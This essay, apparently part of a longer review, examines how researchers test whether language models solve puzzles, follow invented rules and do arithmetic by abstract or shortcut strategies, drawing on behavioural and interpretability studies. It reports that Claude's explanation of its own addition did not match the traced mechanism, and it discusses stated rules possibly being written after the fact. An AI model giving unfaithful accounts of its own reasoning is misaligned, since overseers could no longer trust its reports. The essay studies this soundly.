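A little over 27 per cent of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people. The figure for people is uncertain because the researchers could not classify nearly a fifth of people's rules. If all of these were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be about 26 per cent, close to o3's. That is unlikely, since only about 9 per cent of people's classified rules were unintended or incorrect.

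People also saw pictures, so they could not have used the order of the digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given the text version might take some of the same shortcuts. They argue that others credited models with human-like abstraction because of high scores on this text format, and that the scores alone don't justify this.

The stated rules also change the comparison between models. o3 solved about 20 percentage points more tasks than Claude, but both models stated the intended rule in about 57 per cent of all tasks, solved or not. About half of o3's lead came from tasks it solved with some other rule. The rest came from o3 more often producing a correct grid when it stated the intended rule.

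### The same puzzles as images

Accuracy fell sharply when the models saw the puzzles as images. Even with Python, o3 solved 29.2 per cent, Claude 6.9 per cent and Gemini 5.8 per cent. They stated the intended rule more often, in 40.0, 14.4 and 23.5 per cent of tasks respectively.

| o3's response | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grid, intended rule | 55% | 20% |
| Correct grid, other rule | 21% | 9% |
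| Wrong grid, intended rule | 2% | 20% |
| Wrong grid, other or unclear rule | 22% | 51% |

With text, o3 often solved a puzzle without stating the intended rule but hardly ever stated the rule without solving the puzzle. With images, it failed half the tasks for which it had stated the intended rule. Beger and colleagues attribute much of this failure to poor vision. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours, and even o3 made visual errors in about half the tasks. Seeing the grid accurately is a task demand, like the counting that Webb and colleagues thought the altered alphabets required. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would overestimate how often o3 found the intended rule from text and underestimate how often it did so from images.

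All three models date from 2025, and newer ones do much better on related puzzles. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark ConceptARC was based on. High accuracy limits how many wrong rules a model can be using, but it doesn't show how many of its correct answers depend on unintended rules.

### Different rules on different runs

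Beger and colleagues also ran each model three times on 48 of the text tasks, without Python. The three grids were either all correct or all wrong in 81.3 per cent of tasks for o3, 72.9 per cent for Gemini and 52.1 per cent for Claude. We can calculate from these figures that the error consistency between two runs of the same model is about 0.67 for o3, 0.58 for Gemini and 0.33 for Claude.

If Claude's errors on one run only loosely resemble its errors on the next, another system with the same strategies would not match them closely either. Claude's errors may differ between runs partly because it often wrote its grid in the wrong format, which counted as an error. Accepting other formats raised its accuracy on the full set from 60.2 to 72.5 per cent.

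The stated rules also varied between runs. Depending on the model, all three runs produced the same class of rule in only 54.2 to 56.4 per cent of tasks. If each model had picked classes at random, in the same overall proportions, all three runs would have matched in 22 to 25 per cent of tasks. The puzzle therefore influenced which class of rule a model stated but often didn't determine it.

Some of the variation may come from the people who classified the rules, because two raters agreed on the same rule about 85 per cent of the time. But two runs of the same model were put in the same class only 66 to 71 per cent of the time, so disagreement between raters is unlikely to explain all of the variation. Much of the rest looks like mixed competence, in which a model uses the intended concept on one attempt and a shortcut on the next. A model's answer on a single run is therefore weak evidence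 of how it usually solves that puzzle.

### Whether the stated rule produced the answer

Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid matched the rule that came with it and found that, for every model, more than 90 per cent did, with both text and images. They take this as evidence that the rules are reasonable guides to how the models reached their answers.

But a model could find the grid without using the rule it states, and then write a rule to fit, as a person might solve a puzzle by intuition and explain it afterwards. A match between the stated rule and the grid is especially weak evidence that the model used that rule when the grid is correct, because the intended rule and a shortcut may both lead to the same grid.

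Wrong grids are more informative. Gemini's rule, for example, sorts the shapes by size and colour number to choose which two to remove, and few other processes would choose the same two. With text, 98.1 per cent of o3's grids matched its rules. Even if all the mismatches were among its wrong grids, roughly nine in ten wrong grids would still match. The rules therefore usually predict o3's particular errors, which makes it less likely that the model just stated whatever rule sounded sensible. It could still have worked out a wrong grid first and then described it accurately.

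If models use the numerical order of the digits, they should do worse when symbols such as "?" and "&" replace them. Beger and colleagues tested this with a later model, GPT-5.2. Over two runs on ARC-AGI-1, its accuracy averaged 79 per cent with digits and 65 per cent with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, accuracy fell from 23 to 15 per cent. This fits the shortcuts that the other models described, but GPT-5.2 may just have had more practice with grids made of digits.

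A better test would be to swap the digits only after the model had stated its rules. If the rules reflect how it solves the puzzles, its accuracy should fall mainly on tasks where the stated rule mentions the order of the digits. Researchers could also replace the model's rule with a different one before it writes the grid. If the grid stayed the same, the written rule was probably not guiding the model's answer.

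### Whether an unintended rule can be abstract

The three classes measure how closely a rule matches the puzzle designer's concept, not how general the rule is. In one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini changed magenta cells to black if they touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues treat this rule as a substitute for the concept of containment, because it checks connections between cells rather than identifying an object with an inside.

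But this rule is also a reasonable definition of "outside", since a place is outside a closed shape if you can get from it to the edge of the grid without crossing the shape. The rule would work for closed shapes of any size, colour or outline, though it would fail in some unusual cases, such as when an opening in the shape met the edge of the grid. It is at least partly abstract, and arguably more general than many people's explanations.

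Other unintended rules are narrower. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked because the shapes on top hid parts of the bottom one. The rule is also partly abstract, since it can apply to shapes the model has never seen. But it would fail if the bottom shape were nearly whole and a shape above it were full of holes. Gemini's sorting rule is narrower still, since it depends on which digit happens to stand for each colour.

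Some of the 27 per cent of o3's correct answers that came with unintended or incorrect rules may therefore be neither memorised nor accidental. Beger and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they point out that an unintended rule is not necessarily wrong. A researcher could measure how general such a rule is by generating new grids on which it and the intended rule give different answers, then counting how many o3 solves. The result would be a degree of transfer, like the pigeons' accuracy on new pictures, rather than one of three classes.

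### Following the rules of invented languages

Researchers can also give a model a rule and test how far it follows it, so they don't have to infer the rule from the model's answers. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, which they tested both with and without written reasoning. They chose rules that conflicted with familiar English patterns, gave no examples of correct output, and ran each model 50 times on each task.

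In one set of tasks, researchers asked the models for an English story, an English story with a list of rare letter pairs such as "qw" included in the prompt, or a story in a new language built from those pairs. A model that only repeated what was in its prompt should have used the rare pairs about equally often in the second and third conditions. The table shows rare pairs as a median share of all letter pairs in the stories, after the researchers removed explanations and other extra text.

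| Model | Plain English story | English story, rare pairs listed | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3 with written reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

The models mostly followed the instruction, but merely seeing the rare pairs also had a small effect, which suggests that two influences acted on the same output. Llama 3, the only model without further training to follow instructions, hardly used the rare pairs in any condition.

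The models only partly followed other rules. In one task, they had to add an irrelevant verb to each verb in a story and mark the added verb with the ending "-qw". When the prompt also asked for verbs unrelated in meaning, the added verbs became less similar to the originals, but the models marked fewer of them correctly.

The hardest tasks involved translating between two invented languages. In one task, which had about 15 requirements, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, so a model that copied the ending would get the tense wrong. All the models' translations were closer to the correct one than random strings were, but copying suitable endings from the prompt could be enough to achieve that. Exact translations are much stronger evidence that a model followed the rules, and Qwen3 with written reasoning occasionally produced them.

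A second translation task had about 17 requirements, and the correct answer used none of the characters in the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with written reasoning scored a median of 0.65, GPT-4o 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 zero. Zimmerman and colleagues think the models did worse because they could no longer use familiar words and punctuation in familiar ways. But this task also had more requirements than the first, which may have added to its difficulty.

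The researchers conclude that superficial word statistics cannot explain all of the models' behaviour. The exact translations and the story results support this, but they don't show why a model follows a rule on one run and breaks it on another. Some outputs, for example, started normally and then collapsed into repetition. Researchers could query a model repeatedly, as with a grid puzzle, and check whether it breaks the same requirements on every run. If familiar English interferes with rules the model could otherwise follow, it should mostly break those that conflict with English.

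## What the inside of a model reveals

Even if a model breaks the same rules on every run, two different processes might explain the pattern. Researchers can also change one part of a language model and leave the rest alone. If the model uses two strategies, the right change should disable one and leave the other working.

A language model passes text through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an internal state, a long list of numbers, and components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers mostly intervene either by disabling a component, often by replacing its output with its average on unrelated text, or by transplanting an internal state from one prompt into another.

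### Three ways to retrieve a pair

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used transplants to find out how models keep track of which things go together. Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and then has to answer "What does Tim love?" Studies with lists of two or three pairs had suggested that models find the answer by its position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three mechanisms:

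- Positional: the model registers that Tim is in the fourth pair and takes the answer from the fourth pair.
- Lexical: the model holds the name "Tim" and looks for the word that goes with it.
- Reflexive: the model holds a pointer to the word "tea" itself and follows it back to that word.

All three mechanisms lead to "tea", so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. The researchers wrote a second prompt in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the model's internal state from the end of this prompt, just before it retrieved an answer, into the same place in the first prompt. With this change, each mechanism would produce a different answer.

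| Mechanism | What the transplant carries over | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | Nothing relevant | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because it was also the right answer to the second prompt, so the transplant could have carried the finished answer instead of a pointer. To check, the researchers used second prompts whose answer did not appear in the first prompt, such as one where Ann loves cod. A finished answer should have made the model respond "cod", but it didn't. The model did give the new word when they transplanted the state from the next layer, where it had already retrieved the answer. The earlier state therefore seems to have contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first prompt.

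### Weights that change with position

The researchers then used lists of 20 groups. Position determined the answer almost by itself when it pointed to the first or last group, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, so the model's information about position seems to be imprecise there rather than missing. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each pointed to one exact group.

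The order of the words determined which of these two mechanisms helped more. A model reads from left to right, so in "Tim loves tea" it can store "Tim" with "tea" when it reaches "tea", but it cannot store "tea" with "Tim" when it reaches "Tim" because it hasn't read "tea" yet. The lexical mechanism therefore cannot answer "Who loves tea?", and the models relied on the reflexive one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this general pattern in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters.

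To predict the answers, they gave each group a score that adds up the three influences, much as Daw and colleagues added planned and habitual values in the two-step task:

score of group i = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The w terms are the mechanisms' weights, and the lexical and reflexive weights vary with position. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ also depends on the position. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers turned the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

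In an invented scoring of the four pairs, the positional mechanism adds 1.5 to the pair it points to and 0.5 to each neighbour, while the lexical mechanism adds 2 to its pair and the reflexive one adds 1. After the transplant, "ale" scores 2.5, "jam" and "pie" 1.5 each, and "tea" 0, so the model answers "ale" 55 per cent of the time. Without the transplant, all three mechanisms point to "tea", and the model gives that answer 96 per cent of the time. Disabling the lexical mechanism would lower this only to 77 per cent, so a model that combines mechanisms can lose one and still usually be right.

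Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the formula on combinations of positions they had not used to set the weights. They scored how closely its predicted probabilities matched the model's actual ones, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The table gives the results for a model with 2 billion parameters and groups of three words.

| Mechanisms in the formula | Question about the first word | Middle word | Last word |
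|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The combined formula averages 0.95 on a measure of how similar the probabilities are, against 0.44 for the older view that the model uses an exact position. This doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95 per cent of answers. A blurred position alone does much better than an exact one, so a good part of the improvement comes from allowing for blur and the rest from adding two more mechanisms.

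Averaging is also a problem here, as it was with children's addition times. The researchers averaged 150 transplants for each combination of positions. A model that used position on some prompts and the name on others could produce similar averages to one that combined both every time. However, when the lexical mechanism pointed to a group near the one favoured by position, its influence grew and that of position shrank. This interaction is easier to explain if both mechanisms contribute to the same answer. Probabilities from single prompts would test this more directly, because a model that combines the two should raise the probability of both groups at once.

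The mixture also depends on the text. When the researchers put irrelevant sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the positional mechanism gained a little, even though it became less precise for groups early in the text. The weights therefore describe a model only on a particular kind of prompt.

### Copying by token and by meaning

Disabling components tests more directly whether one strategy can work without another. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) did this with copying in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. A person can copy a sentence letter by letter, or read it and write down the words. Only the first method works on a string of random letters.

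In Llama-2-7b, an older Meta model, researchers found two sets of attention heads that correspond roughly to these methods. Token heads attend to the next token and copy it. Concept heads attend to the end of the next word, which may be several tokens long, and copy the word as a whole. They disabled the strongest heads in each set and gave the model lists of words to copy or translate.

| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
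|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Translate words, or give synonyms or antonyms | Still works | Gets worse |
| Copy English words | Still works | Still works |

The model could copy English words with either set disabled, so it has two ways to do this. If it has no others, disabling both sets should prevent it from copying English words.

With 32 token heads disabled, the model also tended to paraphrase a sentence it was supposed to copy. In one example it left out "not without pleasure" and replaced "comments to" with "comments on". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a shorter form with the same meaning. Feucht and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, a condition in which people can understand a written word without access to its sound or spelling. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" after a brain injury.

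An experiment supports the idea that concept heads carry meaning. Researchers took the output of these heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted it while the model was processing a prompt that asked for a different word in Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child", which it could not have produced by copying the spelling of the Spanish or Italian word.

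The two sets are not fully separate, since some heads attend to both the next token and the end of the word. Disabling concept heads also separated the tasks less clearly when each word was a single token. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results to Llama-2-7b, but the effect of disabling token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

### Approximate and exact addition

At first sight, addition looks like another case of two strategies. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two paths:

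1. On the approximate path, the model combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and gets "near 92".
2. On the exact path, it combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and gets "ends in 5".
3. The two results together favour 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The exact path seems to use a memorised table of one-digit sums. The component for "6 plus 9" was also active in texts that contained no written sum. In one, the model had to complete the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it can do by adding the volume number to 1959. When the researchers replaced the component for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Only the last digit changed, and it matched the last digit of 9 plus 9.

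When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The answer was correct and the method was plausible, but the tracing did not find that method. The tracing could have missed other paths, however, because it used a simplified replacement for part of the network, which reproduced that part's activity with an error of about 22 per cent.

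Two other papers explain differently how models add. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already described language models' arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules in individual neurons. They classified one neuron, for example, as responding to results between 4 and 6, and the numbers it promoted most strongly included "5" and "005". Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed instead that three mid-sized models use a single algorithm, called the Clock.

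In the Clock, adding a number is like turning a hand around a dial. On a dial with ten marks, a hand that starts at 6 and moves 9 marks forward ends at 5. On a dial with a hundred marks, a hand that starts at 36 and moves 59 marks forward ends at 95, though if the marks are hard to read, we might learn only that the answer is near 95. Together, the two dials give the exact answer. The two paths in Claude could therefore be the same operation at two levels of precision.

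### Why several parts may be one strategy

The main objection to using internal evidence for mixed competence is that every algorithm has parts, so finding several components doesn't show that a model has several strategies. For example, *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) found that a model with a single layer adds long numbers by working on each digit separately and in parallel. The model is still using one method, as is a child who adds the units and the tens separately.

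Finding that two components matter for different problems does not show that a model has two strategies either. Suppose a child adds in columns, and we could make the child write 0 in one of them. With a 0 forced into the tens column, the child would still get 3 + 4 right but would get 30 + 40 wrong. With a 0 forced into the units column, the child would get 30 + 40 right but 3 + 4 wrong. The two changes spoil different problems, although the child uses the same strategy for both.

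A strategy has to produce an answer by itself, so researchers can use interventions to meet the objection in two main ways. They can show that the model still answers some items correctly whichever component is removed, which means that either one is enough for those items. Or they can set the components against each other and show that each pushes the model towards its own complete answer. In both cases, they should also be able to predict the model's errors on new items from what each component does alone.

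Copying meets the first standard, because Llama-2-7b could copy English words with either set of heads disabled. It also made the errors we would expect from a model that copies by meaning. Retrieval meets the second standard, at least for the positional and lexical mechanisms, which pull towards "jam" and "ale" after the transplant. It is less clear whether the reflexive mechanism does, because the model must already have located the right word to have a pointer to it. Following the pointer may therefore be just the last step of a longer process.

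The two addition paths meet neither standard for 36 + 59. "Near 92" and "ends in 5" are not complete answers, and the model needs both to get 95. If researchers disabled the exact path, we would expect errors such as 94 or 96, while disabling the approximate path should produce errors such as 85 or 105, and both kinds of error would come from one damaged method. But the approximate path alone could answer "Is 36 + 59 more than 80?", so the same component can be a strategy for one question and only part of a strategy for another.

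The number of parts researchers find may also depend on the tool they use. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied the method used on Claude to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in a task of judging which numbers are greater than another. It recovered interesting structure, but this differed in some ways from what an earlier study had found by other means. A count of parts is therefore weaker evidence than a prediction about what the model will do when one of them is missing.

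### A direction between recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made a broader claim: a single feature of a model's internal state shifts it between recall and reasoning. They gave four small models questions that seemed to need reasoning, such as a sum, and questions that seemed to need memory, such as the capital of the USA. They then calculated

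direction = average state on reasoning questions − average state on memory questions

Suppose an internal state had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) on reasoning questions and (1, 1) on memory questions. The direction would be the difference between these averages, (2, 0). Adding half of it to a state of (1, 2) would give (2, 2), which is closer to the reasoning average.

The difference was one of degree. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in a large test required. Questions with higher ratings tended to lie further along the direction, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. Programming problems fell near the boundary, and Hong and colleagues attribute this to the problems requiring both memory and reasoning.

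These ratings describe what a question seems to require, which may differ from how the model answers it. A model that had memorised the answer to a maths problem might still have an internal state typical of maths problems. However, the same direction separated the two kinds of question across several subjects and in both English and Chinese, so it is probably not just a response to particular words.

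Hong and colleagues also added the direction on reasoning questions and subtracted it on memory questions, and report that all four models improved on both. This is better evidence than the correlation, because it shows that the direction affects answers. But they chose whether to add or subtract according to the type of question, and tuned the amount on separate questions. Adding the direction might have helped by making the model treat a question more like a typical maths problem, without reducing its use of recall.

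A sharper test would use familiar problems with one number changed, since models sometimes give the old answer to these. If the direction controls the balance between recall and reasoning, adding it should make models give the old answer less often and the correct new answer more often.

### Memorised answers that depend on calculation

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Reason to Rote* that recall and reasoning are only partly separable, although the idea of a model shifting between them suggests that it can do one without the other. They trained small models from scratch on four-digit sums, 5 per cent of which had wrong answers. For example, a model might learn that 3012 + 2473 = 7143, when the correct answer is 5485. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the corresponding digit of the correct one, so correct addition could not produce any part of it.

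By the end of training, the model gave nearly all the wrong answers it had been taught and also added new numbers almost perfectly. It might have skipped the calculation whenever it recognised a corrupted sum, or calculated every sum and then replaced some of the results.

Du and colleagues read the first digit of an answer from the model's intermediate layers, treating each as if it were the final layer. One layer before the end, this gave the correct digit for about 50 per cent of the corrupted sums and the memorised wrong digit for about 10 per cent. At the final layer, the figures were about 0 and 100 per cent. The model was apparently working out the right answer to many corrupted sums before giving the wrong one.

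The memory and the calculation could still have run side by side, so a second task tested whether the memory needed the calculation. The model had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen, but for some questions the model had memorised a wrong name. It could in principle recall this name from the question alone. Yet when the researchers erased the information about the intermediate person (Drew, in this example) from the model's internal state, the model became less likely to give the memorised name. The effect was smaller than on correct answers to new questions, but still substantial.

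The dependence was much weaker in the other direction. In the addition model, one neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The model had memorised the wrong answer 6108 for 3536 + 4028, which equals 7564. On that sum, the neuron's activity fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, while its pattern on other sums hardly changed. When the researchers restored the higher layers' earlier activity, the model lost much of its memory for wrong answers but still added new numbers correctly.

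Calculation could therefore work without the memorised answers, though recalling them relied partly on calculation. This is a problem for the recall formula, which treats recall as separate from the rule. If recall uses the rule's intermediate results, a problem that defeats the rule may also disrupt recall. Du and colleagues suggest that this result may also explain why small changes to a prompt can disrupt a memorised answer. In their explanation, the calculation is still going on, and the model gives the calculated result when recall fails.

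Their models had only four or eight layers and answered without written reasoning. They also memorised answers that broke a rule they had already learned. A large model that recalls someone's phone number has no calculation to build on, so its memory might work quite differently.

### How tasks cluster inside a model

Internal states can also be evidence about graded competence. Mondorf and colleagues examined the internal states of Qwen3.5-27B, which had often solved some but not all of the ten queries in a ConceptARC-100 task. They wanted to find out which tasks the model represents similarly. A model might group tasks by how the grids look, by the operation the rule performs (such as recolouring or removing objects), or by the concept the task is meant to test (such as "inside and outside").

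They recorded the model's state after it had read a task's three examples, and averaged it over eight sets of examples for the same task. They then compared each task with two others, one that shared a label and one that did not, and calculated how often the one with the shared label was closer. By chance, this would happen half the time. The table gives the results at layer 39, where the separation by operation was greatest.

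| Shared label | How often the task with the shared label was closer |
|---|---|
| Operation performed on the objects | 73.4% |
| Intended concept | 64.5% |
| Layout of the grid | 62.5% |
| Way of selecting the objects | 57.7% |

A task that recolours objects inside a shape tends to be closer to one that recolours objects above a line than to one that removes objects inside a shape. In the earliest layers, however, the model grouped tasks mainly by layout.

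Tasks with the same operation may also look alike, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only tasks with similar grids. The figure for operations fell only from 73.4 to 71.6 per cent. The grids' visible features, such as colours and sizes, separated the operations only about 60 per cent of the time.

This looks like partial abstraction, because the model's grouping by operation extends across many different grids and rules but doesn't closely follow the intended concepts. The model may still represent the concepts despite their lower figure, since comparing whole internal states can miss information that occupies only a small part of them. The concept and operation labels also overlap, because half of the 16 concepts, such as "copy", are defined by what happens to the objects. Some of the separation by concept may therefore be separation by operation.

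Mondorf and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational, so the model may group tasks by operation without using these groups to solve them. They suggest shifting the model's internal state for a task towards a different group to see what it does. For instance, on a task whose rule is to turn the red cells inside a rectangle green, researchers could shift the state towards tasks that remove objects. If the model then removed the red cells inside the rectangle and left those outside it alone, the state would be guiding the choice of operation, and the model would be representing which cells to change separately from what to do with them.
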